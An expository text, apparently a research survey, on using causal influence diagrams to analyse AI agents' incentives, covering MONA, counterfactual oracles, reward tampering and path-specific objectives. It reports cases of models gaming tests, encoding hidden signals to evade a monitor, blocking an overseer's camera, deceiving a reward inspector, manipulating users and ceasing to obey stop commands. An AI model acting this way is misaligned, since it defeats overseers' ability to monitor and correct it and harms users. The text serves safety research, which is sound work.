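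The researchers also simulated a news recommender, with 20 trials and 20 agents in each population. Population-based training improved accuracy, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. At the same accuracy, the extra shift appeared only among agents that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating agents through different copies of the environment, so that one agent's investment would benefit another. In most settings of the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation close to its level without population-based training, but it didn't work in the news simulation.

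The result means that the discount factor alone doesn't determine which utility nodes to draw in a causal influence diagram. If developers train several versions of a recommender and keep the one with the most clicks after a month, they are selecting for clicks over the whole month, even if each version learns only from the next click.

### Optimising one step at a time

*MONA* deliberately uses a short objective. Its agent maximises the reward for its current action plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The overseer can therefore encourage long plans. The diagram still shows the later states and rewards, but those rewards are not utility nodes, so the paper's theorem can rule out a control incentive on them.

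The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, and had two steps each.

In a coding task, the model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A second model scored the tests on validity and correctness but not thoroughness, and the program earned reward for passing them. Over ten runs, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on the separate tests.

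In a loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Over five runs, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never penalised them. They had learned to encode nationality in the tone of their summaries. One summary of a Welsh applicant was noticeably warmer than the summary of an English applicant with identical finances. When the researchers switched the nationality on an application, these models performed much worse, while models trained with MONA were unaffected.

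The criterion for soluble diagrams also doesn't cover the loan task. If we draw the model as one agent with two decisions, writing the summary and reading it, the best way to make each decision depends on how the model makes the other, so neither can be solved first.

The third environment was a gridworld in which an agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent could get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. With a perfect overseer, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box as intended, while agents that optimised over longer spans learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer span to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there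 was a span at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

The paper also reports an experiment with a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The bidders sometimes tried to collude during training, but they settled on competitive bidding under both methods, so the experiment showed no benefit from MONA.

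MONA's protection depends on how the overseer reaches approval. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers computed the approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The model again learned to hide signals of nationality in its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to their tone. The diagram for this variant needs a path from the summary through the frozen copy's decision to the approval. An analyst who drew approval as a judgement of the summary alone would wrongly rule out an incentive to influence the frozen copy's decision.

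An objective covering a few steps is harder to analyse than one covering a single step. Suppose an agent always optimises the next two rewards. At step 1 it cares about the rewards at steps 1 and 2, but at step 2 it will also care about the reward at step 3. Its action at step 2 can therefore affect a reward it cares about at step 1, but will depend partly on one it does not yet care about. *MONA* describes this interaction as complicated and hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimising over the whole episode. The agent's goal changes from step to step, as it does under current-reward-function optimisation, so the analyst again has to decide whether the agent plans for the change.

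The paper acknowledges that an agent trained this way will not discover good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good, such as the surprising move 37 that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The agent can still do better than imitation. The paper proves that a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the value that the expert's policy would go on to achieve.

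The length of a step, which developers have to choose, also matters because MONA does not prevent a trick that fits within one step. In the coding task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If developers treated writing the tests and the program as a single step, writing easy tests would fit within it too, and MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning for this task. The paper advises developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately.

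## Missing, extra and reversed arrows

A control incentive requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. Adding an arrow can create such a path but can't remove one, so it never reduces the set of variables that may have a control incentive. Leaving out a real arrow can therefore lead to a false clearance, in which the graph rules out an incentive that the system has, while drawing an arrow that doesn't exist can lead to a false alarm, in which the graph allows an incentive that the system lacks.

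*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) proves a similar result for root-cause analysis, which looks for the component that made a system fail. A graph with missing arrows can rule out the component that caused the failure, and a graph with extra arrows can leave in components that the true graph rules out.

Adding one arrow to a diagram can be enough to undo a clearance. In the redesigned recommender, the reward is the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinion, so no arrow runs from the influenced opinion to the reward. *Agent Incentives* warns that the prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user, and suggests predicting how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it alone. If the platform kept retraining the prediction model on users whom the recommender had already influenced, the arrow would return, and an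 objective that covered later rounds would then allow an incentive to change opinions. The clearance in *MONA* similarly requires the overseer to approve an action before seeing later states. If the overseer waited to see them, the diagram would need an arrow from a later state to the approval.

In a diagram with one decision, adding or removing an information link never changes a control verdict. The link points into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision can't return to it because the graph has no loops. Adding or removing the link can change the other two verdicts in either direction.

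### When an extra arrow removes an incentive

Suppose an AI has a plan that may be harmful, and a supervisor tells it to go ahead or stop. W is whether the plan is harmful, X is the supervisor's command, D is the AI's choice and U is its utility. The arrows are W → X, W → U, X → D and D → U. The command has no direct effect on utility, and the AI uses it only as evidence about the plan.

Half of all plans are harmful, and the supervisor's command is right 90% of the time. Carrying out a safe plan earns the AI 1, carrying out a harmful one earns −1, and stopping earns 0. The AI earns 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4 on average by obeying. It has a response incentive on the command, because ignoring the command would earn it at most 0 on average. The command also has positive value of control, because the AI would earn 0.5 on average if it could correct the supervisor's mistakes.

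Adding the arrow W → D lets the AI see for itself whether the plan is harmful. It then earns 0.5 without looking at the command, and both incentives disappear. In the graph, W blocks the only route by which the command carried information about utility. The minimal reduction therefore omits the link X → D, which leaves no path from X to the decision or to utility.

Leaving W out of the diagram gives the same verdicts for the wrong reason:

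| What the diagram shows | Response incentive on the command | Value of control on the command |
|---|---|---|
| The AI sees only the command | Possible | Possible |
| The AI also sees whether the plan is harmful | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| No node for whether the plan is harmful | Ruled out | Ruled out |

In the last row, the analyst omits a common cause of the command and the utility, which is the same mistake as dropping the original opinion from the recommender's diagram. The omission makes the command look useless, although the real AI relies on it.

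A designer usually wants an AI to respond to a stop command. This example suggests that an AI that obeys only because the command is informative may stop obeying when it becomes a better judge than its supervisor. An analyst who overlooked the AI's ability to inspect the plan would miss this change.

Adding an arrow can rule out a previously possible incentive only if the arrow is an information link, meaning one that points into a decision node. If we add an arrow into a chance or utility node, that node need not depend on its new parent, so every model on the old graph is also a model on the new one, and any incentive that was possible before is still possible. An information link makes new policies available to the agent, and one of those may make an old source of information worthless.

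### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

An analyst might hope to settle the arrows by collecting data on how the system behaves. Take three variables with values 0 and 1, and let X always copy the decision D. In one graph, D → X → U, utility copies X. In the other, D → X and D → U, utility copies D directly. If the agent chooses 1 with probability $p$, both models give

$$P(D=X=U=1)=p, \qquad P(D=X=U=0)=1-p.$$

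The two models give the same probabilities under every policy. But if the agent makes its optimal choice, 1, and we replace X with the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, utility falls to 0 in the first model and stays at 1 in the second. The agent therefore has a control incentive on X only in the first model.

Exact copying is unusual, but a hidden common cause can produce the same ambiguity without it. For example, posts might shape users' opinions, with one user in ten being contrary and reacting in the opposite way. In one model, clicks follow the user's opinion. In the other, opinion has no effect on clicks, and a contrary temperament reverses each of them separately. Both models predict the same data, even if the platform assigns posts at random. An analyst who noticed that clicks track opinions among users who saw the same post might draw an arrow from opinion to clicks,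 which would be a false alarm under the second model. Telling the models apart would require changing users' opinions by some means other than the posts, without directly affecting their clicks.

Reversing an arrow removes one connection and adds another, so it can cause either kind of error. Suppose posts make users angry, anger changes their opinions, and opinions affect clicks. If the analyst draws the middle arrow from opinion to anger, the path from posts to clicks disappears, and the graph wrongly rules out control incentives on anger and opinion. Assigning posts at random would expose this mistake, because opinions would differ between users who saw different posts.

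Showing random posts can't reveal a reversed arrow between two variables that the decision doesn't affect. Suppose a recommender observes a user's search history. A response incentive on the user's interests is possible if interests shape searches, because changing the interests would then change the posts, but it is ruled out if searches shape interests. The recommender's choices affect neither variable, so varying its policy can't show which way the arrow points. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives a pair of graphs of this kind, along with a pair that differ by a missing arrow from X to U. Within each pair, the graphs have identical probabilities under every policy but different incentives.

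### A weaker meaning of "causal"

The appendix uses these pairs to reject an older and less demanding definition of a causal influence diagram. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013; first presented in 1994) defines cause relative to the decisions someone can make. A set of variables C causes a variable Y if the decisions can change Y but cannot change it further once the value of C is given, and no smaller set meets this condition. The paper calls an influence diagram causal if the decisions make no further difference to any variable once the values of its parents are given.

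Heckerman and Shachter's definition rules out some diagrams that fit the probabilities. In their example, someone bets on a fair coin and the diagram has no node for the coin. The chance of winning is one half whichever side the person picks, so a diagram with no arrow from the bet to the win fits the probabilities. Yet on any particular toss, changing the bet changes whether the person wins, so the definition requires the arrow.

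The definition also allows arrows that aren't causal. Suppose a gene affects both lung cancer and heart health, while smoking affects only the cancer and diet affects only the heart. If the modeller leaves out the gene, lung cancer and heart health are still correlated, so the diagram needs extra arrows between variables. Those arrows can make heart health look like an effect of smoking, although smoking doesn't change it. An incentive analysis of that diagram could wrongly flag an agent that benefits from a healthy heart.

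The weaker definition is often enough for choosing an action. Heckerman (2013) points out in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* that a decision-maker who uses it doesn't have to find a causal explanation for every dependency. In the copying example, someone choosing D needs to know only that utility will match D. Both graphs are causal in the weaker sense, even if utility really copies X. But a control incentive depends on what would happen if X changed while D stayed the same. No available decision produces that change, so the weaker definition doesn't determine whether the arrow from X to U belongs in the graph. *Agent Incentives* notes that the definitions coincide if the modeller adds a decision that can set each variable.

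A drawback of the stronger definition is that we must already know whether an intervention affects the outcome other than through the variable it is meant to change. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, give the example of a gift of stolen money. The gift makes someone wealthier, but knowing that the money is stolen may also make them unhappy, so the gift may not be a clean test of how wealth affects happiness. Similarly, a persuasive article used to change a user's opinion might also change how much the user wants to be online.

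### Predictions that make themselves true

A single arrow can decide whether the graph of a forecasting system allows a control incentive. The system answers a question and earns reward if the answer matches what happens. In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues draw ordinary supervised learning with no arrow from the answer to the state of the world, because the correct labels don't depend on what the system says. This graph rules out a control incentive on the state. If the developers instead collect the labels after people have acted on the answers, the answer can affect the state, so the graph needs the arrow. The path answer → state → reward then makes the incentive possible.

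Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing. If a trusted system forecasts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%, so the forecast is right 90% of the time. If the system forecasts survival, the chance stays at 30%, so the forecast is right 70% of the time. A system that maximises accuracy therefore forecasts failure, which makes the bank more likely to fail.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is designed to remove this incentive. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on single decisions, describe a training procedure that begins with a biased coin toss:

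- In read mode, people read the answer, but the reward is 0 whatever happens. This cuts the arrows into the reward.
- In reward mode, nobody reads the answer. A machine later compares it with the outcome and gives a reward of 1 or −1. This cuts the arrow from the answer to the state.

In each mode, one of the two arrows on the path is missing. The oracle should forecast that the bank will survive, because an unread forecast of failure would be right only 30% of the time. The oracle must also not know which mode it is in, because every answer earns 0 in read mode, and an oracle that knew it was in that mode would have no reason to give a good answer.

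Combining the modes into one ordinary diagram would lose this result. The coin would be a chance node, and the diagram would need both arrows because each is active some of the time. It would then contain the full path and produce a false alarm, although no coin toss activates both arrows. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that influence diagrams are poorly suited to cases where one node's value determines the structure of the rest, so they draw a separate diagram for each mode. In their comparison of frameworks, they instead use a twin network, which shows the actual world beside a counterfactual one in which nobody reads the answer. Only the counterfactual state affects the reward.

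Omitting the arrow in reward mode is correct only if nobody reads the answer. If the answer leaks with probability $\varepsilon$, a forecast of failure is right with probability $0.3 + 0.6\varepsilon$, which exceeds 0.7 only when $\varepsilon$ is above two thirds. With any leak at all, the graph allows a control incentive, and the oracle has one by the formal definition, because the state that a different answer would have produced gives a different expected reward. But when $\varepsilon$ is below two thirds, the oracle still does best to forecast survival.

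*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. Someone who asks what would happen if nobody read the answer does then read it. For example, an oracle might correctly put the chance of an outbreak at 60% if nobody reads the forecast, but readers may get vaccinated and reduce the chance to 10%. The paper prefers to ask for a forecast that stays correct after people have read it:

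$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{answer} = p) = p.$$

This equation often has several solutions. If depositors panic whenever the published chance of failure is above 50%, then 30% and 90% are both correct forecasts for the bank, and a forecaster who chooses between them is also choosing how likely the bank is to fail.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design that requires training in which the consequences of a prediction don't shape the predictor. The design treats published predictions as variables set by intervention. When several forecasts are self-consistent, a separate component selects one by explicit criteria that people can audit. This removes the predictor's incentive to steer the outcome, but someone still has to write the criteria.

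A designer can also leave the arrows in place and change what the system gains from them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) trains predictors in zero-sum competition to forecast what would follow from each available action. If all the predictors have the same information, steering events towards an easily predicted outcome need not give any of them an advantage over the others. The paper proves that such competition can reward honesty under this assumption, but it tests the method only in a toy environment. A path from prediction to outcome to reward still exists, so the graphical criterion can't show that this design is safe, and the argument for its safety has to come from the scoring rule.

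### Three missing arrows in the reward-tampering results

The results about agents that judge their plans by their current reward function also depend on absent arrows. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to show that an agent which plans for changes can have reason only to preserve its reward function. They need two of the three to show that an agent which plans as if it will keep control has no reason to influence it:

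| Assumption | Arrows left out | Plans for the change | Plans as if in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Implemented reward function → state | Needed | Needed |
| Uninformative | Intended reward function → state | Needed | Not needed |
| State-based | Later reward function → reward as judged now | Needed | Needed |

The reward function is not private if others can read it and act on what they find. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Inspection by developers could also give an agent a reason to change its reward function. Suppose an inspector removes all the rocks from the gridworld if the agent's program rewards rocks. An agent that has this program, and plans as if the program will stay in control, expects to collect two rocks if it first rewrites the program to reward diamonds, and none if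 it doesn't. It therefore rewrites the program to deceive the inspector, but it has miscalculated, because the new program will make it collect diamonds. Inspecting the reward function as a safety measure can thus invalidate the argument that the agent won't tamper with it.

If the reward function is informative, an agent that plans for changes may modify it because the user's reaction could reveal something about what will happen next. The agent that plans as if in control doesn't need the assumption that the reward function is uninformative, since it plans as though its later decisions won't take later reward functions into account. The assumption looks doubtful wherever people and agents share an environment. Everitt and colleagues mention work in which Rohin Shah and others infer what people want from the state of the world, which is possible only if people's preferences affect that state.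 A common cause can also break the assumption, so if the diagram includes unknown rules for how the environment changes, the paper requires that those rules and the reward function have no ancestor in common.

The state-based assumption fails if the current reward function depends on later reward functions as well as on rocks and diamonds. For example, it might score a future by the number that the later reward program will print. The agent could then raise its score by making that program print a larger number, which is the original tampering problem.

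The analysis of the "direct learning" agent also assumes that a similar set of arrows is absent, including one from the user's data to the reward. If that arrow exists, as it does in reward modelling, the agent may gain by corrupting the data. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully satisfy these assumptions, but argue that stating them at least lets designers judge each case, and that the assumptions would be easy to miss without a causal diagram.

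### Drawing every doubtful arrow

Since extra arrows can only add control incentives, a cautious analyst can draw every arrow that might exist. If this graph has no path from the decision through X to utility, removing doubtful arrows can't create one, so the analyst doesn't need to know which of them are real. If the direction of an arrow is uncertain, the analyst has to test each direction separately, because drawing both arrows would create a loop. For response incentives and value of control, the analyst also has to test each plausible set of information links. Developers can often find out which links exist by checking what the system receives as input.

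The obvious objection to a fully permissive graph is that it clears almost nothing. If the analyst puts the variables in time order and draws an arrow from each one to every later one, any variable between the decision and the final utility lies on a path from one to the other. The graph clears only variables that come before the decision, which the analyst could have cleared without a diagram.

*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) reports an experiment with false arrows in a related problem, estimating a causal effect using two instruments. Instruments are variables that influence the outcome only through the supposed cause. With the correct graph, the outermost bounds on the effect were 0.01 and 0.41. Adding a false arrow from one instrument to the outcome widened them to −0.23 and 0.59, and adding one from each widened them to −0.35 and 0.67.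 The wider bounds still contained the correct ones but no longer showed whether the effect was positive.

The objection is right about the fully permissive graph, but an analyst does not have to draw every possible arrow. To clear a variable X that comes after the decision, the analyst must cut either every path from the decision to X or every path from X to utility. The analyst can list the arrows that must be absent, justify leaving out each one, and draw all the others. Leaving out arrows into the reward is often easier to defend because, as *Agent Incentives* observes, many causal relationships follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. A designer can check whether the reward program takes a user's opinion as an input, but would find it much harder to show that no post ever affects anyone's opinion. The check must also cover indirect routes, such as clicks that depend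 on opinion.

### Limiting how strong a doubtful arrow can be

Drawing an arrow allows an effect of any size, while omitting it assumes that it affects nobody. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) develops an intermediate option for estimating causal effects. It lets an omitted arrow affect at most a share $\theta$ of the population and calculates the tightest bounds on the causal effect of interest that are consistent with the data. Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the original model, and $\theta = 1$ removes the assumption. Raising $\theta$ never narrows the bounds. The robustness value is the smallest $\theta$ at which the data no longer determine whether that effect is positive or negative. The method also covers hidden common causes and limits on how people respond, for models whose variables have a finite number of values.

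Duarte applies it to an experiment on whether voting is habit-forming. Some people received a message saying that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. Among those who voted because of the message, voting in one election appeared to raise the probability of voting in a later one by 12.4 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the message affected later voting only by getting people to vote the first time. If the message could have affected later voting directly for about 1% of people, the data no longer show that voting once has a positive effect on voting later, even with 229,435 observations.

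In a second application, on education and Brexit, people with an undergraduate degree were about 10 percentage points less likely to vote Leave than people whose education ended with A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. The conclusion that the degree lowered support for Leave holds as long as hidden common causes are allowed to act without restriction in less than about 6.5% of the population. With no limit on hidden causes, the effect could lie anywhere from −56.8 to +43.2 points, so a fully permissive causal graph is uninformative here too.

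We can use the same idea to limit the size of a control incentive. Suppose the clearance of a user's opinion depends on there being no path from opinion to clicks, but such a path may exist for a share $\theta$ of users. If $m$ is the difference between the most and the fewest clicks that one user can produce, the average effect that passes through opinion satisfies

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}-\mathcal{U}]\bigr| \le \theta m.$$

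The effect is at most $m$ for each user in that share and zero for everyone else. Say $m$ is 10 and an inflammatory post gets 0.3 fewer clicks than a calm one before any effect through opinion. Showing everyone the inflammatory post can then benefit the recommender on average only if $\theta$ is above 3%. An ordinary diagram would show a possible incentive for any $\theta$ above zero.

Such a bound needs a reward with a known range and a defensible limit on $\theta$. An estimate of $\theta$ from an old recommender may be too low for a new one that finds more persuasive posts. An average over all users can also hide what happens to a few of them. If the recommender can identify the 1% whose clicks depend on their opinions, it may gain up to 10 clicks from each by showing the inflammatory post only to them.

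## How the objective was trained, and how to test a diagram

A diagram can mislead a safety analyst even when every arrow is correct, because it doesn't show where the rule behind the utility node came from. In the redesigned recommender, which earns reward for predicted clicks, no arrow runs from the influenced opinion to the reward, so *Agent Incentives* finds no control incentive on opinion. Kenton and colleagues reply that this verdict depends on how the platform trained its click predictor, and that the graph doesn't show this.

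### One graph, two recommenders

In the first numerical example, each post draws some clicks by itself. A user whom the calm post leaves settled adds 3 more, and a user whom the inflammatory post leaves heated adds 6. The platform could fit its predictor to ordinary click logs, or it could predict what the user would click if their opinion were still as settled as it was before they saw the post.

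| Post | Clicks predicted from ordinary logs | Clicks predicted for the original user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Inflammatory | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

A recommender rewarded with the log-based predictions shows the inflammatory post, and one rewarded with the other predictions shows the calm post. Both predictors take the same inputs, so the two recommenders have the same graph.

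The formal definition of a control incentive doesn't distinguish them either. If we give the user of the log-based recommender a settled opinion instead of a heated one, predicted clicks stay at 7, because the predictor doesn't take the new opinion as an input. By this definition, the recommender has no control incentive on opinion. Yet it makes users heated because heated users click more.

A mechanised graph shows the difference. For the predictor trained on logs, it contains this chain of mechanism variables:

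- how posts change opinions → how clicks are predicted → the recommender's policy

For the predictor of the original user's clicks, the chain is shorter, and no arrow leaves the mechanism for how posts change opinions:

- how clicks are predicted → the recommender's policy

We can check the longer chain by imagining users who don't get upset by inflammatory posts. Their logs would show 5 clicks for the calm post and 4 for the inflammatory one, so a recommender trained on predictions from those logs would switch to the calm post. Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as the sign of goal-directed influence.

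*Agent Incentives* gives its warning about how to train the predictor in the text, not in the graph. Its remedy, predicting clicks for each post offered alone, might not be enough. In this example, the inflammatory post gets 7 clicks even when offered alone if the platform counts the clicks a user makes after reacting to it.

Kenton and colleagues say the example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis in general, including the analysis in several papers by members of their own team. They conclude that an analyst can trust the method only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. They consider this assumption reasonable in many settings, because causal models often treat mechanisms as independent. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in every country. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives a less optimistic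 assessment of the method, and lists as a disadvantage that the right nodes and arrows for a particular training setup are often ambiguous or counterintuitive.

### Reward models trained on human feedback

Developers often train language models with reward modelling, using people's ratings of answers as the feedback. The mechanism of the reward then has an incoming arrow by design, because a reward model is meant to change when people's judgements change.

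Whether this arrow undermines a verdict depends on which variable the verdict is about. Suppose every rater gives a careful answer 6. A confident but wrong answer persuades half the raters, who give it 9, while the rest give it 5, for an average of 7. The reward model learns to score the confident answer higher, and the language model learns to write it. In a diagram of the finished system, the answer affects both the reader's beliefs and the score, but no arrow leads from the beliefs to the score, so the graph rules out a control incentive on those beliefs. But if the confident answer had persuaded nobody, it would have averaged 5, and training would have favoured the careful answer.

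Freezing the reward model before training the language model prevents the language model from gaining by changing people's later ratings, but the reward model's scores already reflect what persuaded the raters.

If the raters and the eventual users are different people, no arrow runs from users' reactions to the reward. This is not very reassuring, because an answer that persuades one group will probably persuade the other. Kenton and colleagues describe the usual independence principle as having two parts: changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one mechanism reveals nothing about the others. Raters and users can therefore meet the first requirement while failing the second.

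The verdict is more reliable for consequences that no rater experiences. If raters judge single answers, their ratings can't reflect whether someone becomes lonelier after six months of using the system. The answers' effect on loneliness then has no influence on the reward model, unless the developers also train it on feedback from long-term users. So Kenton and colleagues' condition probably fails for the beliefs, moods and trust that shape a rating, which are the main concern when analysing manipulation, but holds more often for slow effects.

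### Path-specific objectives

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the predictor in *Agent Incentives* was probably intended to be of a different kind, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe in more detail in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Their method rewards an agent only for those effects of its actions that do not pass through certain parts of the world.

They call a part of the world delicate if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, since designers may have no acceptable way to rank them. The price of an asset is another, because deliberately moving it may be illegal market manipulation. The method separates the delicate state $Z$ from the rest of the environment. It then compares each action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$, and the agent chooses the action with the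 highest expected value of

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}.$$

This is the utility that would follow if the agent took action $a$ now and followed policy $\pi$ later, while the delicate state developed as it would have after the default action. The full definition also subtracts the utility of the default, which is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choice. In the recommender, suppose opinion is the delicate state and the calm post is the default. The calm post then scores 5 and the inflammatory one scores 4, because both are evaluated with a settled user.

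The designers have to estimate how the delicate state would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate what would happen under a policy that the designers trust.
- **State baseline:** write down a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself.
- **Fixed state:** assume that the delicate state stays as it is now.

The estimate must not depend on anything that the agent's action affects, because that would bring the incentive back.

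The researchers first tested the idea on a small problem in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can barge the person into a river. The researchers used the person's position as the delicate state and held it fixed. To judge the results, they also calculated a score that the agents never saw, which included a penalty of 11 for barging.

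| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Takes the short path only if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent still responds to the person's position. If a random action pushes the person into the river, the agent uses the path that opens up, but it never pushes the person in to open that path.

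The second test used the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and population-based training every 10 steps over 2,000 steps. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty with good recommendations. Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. None meaningfully harmed accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Rotating the recommenders between environments, as Krueger and colleagues had tried, reduced drift at first but later made the recommenders more accurate, which increased the drift.

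Preferences still drifted under every method, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third requirement, stability, which means that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. But they also describe a case where removing the incentive would not protect a user, because the content that most interests the user happens to radicalise them.

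The choice of default can also reverse the agent's preference. Suppose instead that a calm post gets 3 clicks from any user, while an inflammatory post gets 6 from a heated user and 1 from a settled one. If the default leaves users settled, the agent prefers the calm post, by 3 clicks to 1. If the default is the platform's existing recommender, which already keeps users heated, the agent prefers the inflammatory post, by 6 clicks to 3. The agent has no incentive to change opinions in either case, but in the second it benefits from the damage the existing recommender has already done.

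The method also can't correct a wrong graph, because the training itself uses the graph. If designers hold opinion fixed but overlook mood, the agent can still gain by making users angry. The obstacles Farquhar and colleagues list include defining the variables, observing states such as beliefs, and deciding which states are delicate. They also point out that experiments alone can't determine these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, though a simulation or further assumptions can.

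This is hard to do for reward models. To remove the reward for persuasion from the confident answer's score, developers would need to know how the persuaded raters would have scored the answer if it had not persuaded them. The other raters gave it 5, but people who resist persuasion may be stricter in general, so their scores may be a poor guide.

### Testing a diagram on a mouse

Kenton and colleagues also propose experiments for checking a diagram. The analyst changes how the world works and checks whether the system's behaviour changes, because watching what the system does is not enough. For example, a rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

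In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese. Its chances are

$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{right}) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

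$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{left}) = 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30,$$

so it goes right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, these numbers swap and a mouse that learns of the change goes left. The mouse also goes left if the cheese stays put and the ice changes so that it usually slips the wrong way.

The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slip rule and the rule for placing the cheese. A change to a mechanism lasts for many trials, so that the mouse has time to learn, while a change to an ordinary variable is made in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning.

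In leave-one-out discovery, the analyst takes two variables at a time, holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second responds. If it responds under any setting of the fixed variables, the analyst draws an arrow from the first to the second. Moving the mouse from one square to the other changes whether it gets the cheese, so there is an arrow from position to cheese. Changing the mouse's choice while holding its position fixed doesn't change whether it gets the cheese, so there is no direct arrow from choice to cheese. The same procedure finds arrows from the slip rule and the cheese rule to the mouse's decision rule.

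The analyst then checks which arrows between mechanisms are terminal. A terminal arrow shows that an agent values a variable for its own sake. The arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule is terminal because it passes two tests. First, the decision rule still responds to the cheese rule after the experimenter removes any further effects of getting the cheese (here there are none). Second, it stops responding if the mouse's choice no longer affects the mouse's position, since the choice is then pointless. The arrow from the slip rule fails the first test, because the mouse has no reason to care how it slips once the experimenter makes finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position.

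A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. Decisions and utilities joined by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. These rules make the mouse's choice a decision, its position a chance node and the cheese a utility, as in the original diagram.

In the recommender example, this final step of translating the mechanised graph into an ordinary influence diagram drops the arrow from how posts change opinions to how clicks are predicted. An ordinary influence diagram cannot represent an arrow between the mechanisms of two non-decision variables. The resulting diagram is correct but still leads to the misleading verdict, so an analyst who runs these experiments should keep the mechanised graph and check it for such arrows.

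### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions are connected to its own utilities by directed paths, and these connections do not join it to another agent.
2. Every agent plays optimally in every situation, including after the experimenter has changed the mechanisms.
3. An agent with several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
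4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. Nothing else adapts for the sake of its consequences.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule based on its parents, and the agents can learn of the change.

Optimal play is a demanding assumption for real systems, because a mouse that fails to notice that the cheese has moved looks the same as one that doesn't want it. An experimenter can easily impose any rule in a simulation, but nobody can make a group of users react to inflammatory posts in whatever way an experiment requires. An analyst can find decisions under weaker conditions, but the procedure may then also label some other variables as decisions.

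Kenton and colleagues consider the separation of agents their most restrictive assumption. It excludes the non-descendant utilities discussed earlier and agents that share a utility. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the robot share a reward, so the procedure finds terminal arrows from that reward to all of their decisions. It groups decisions by these arrows and therefore merges the human and the robot into one agent.

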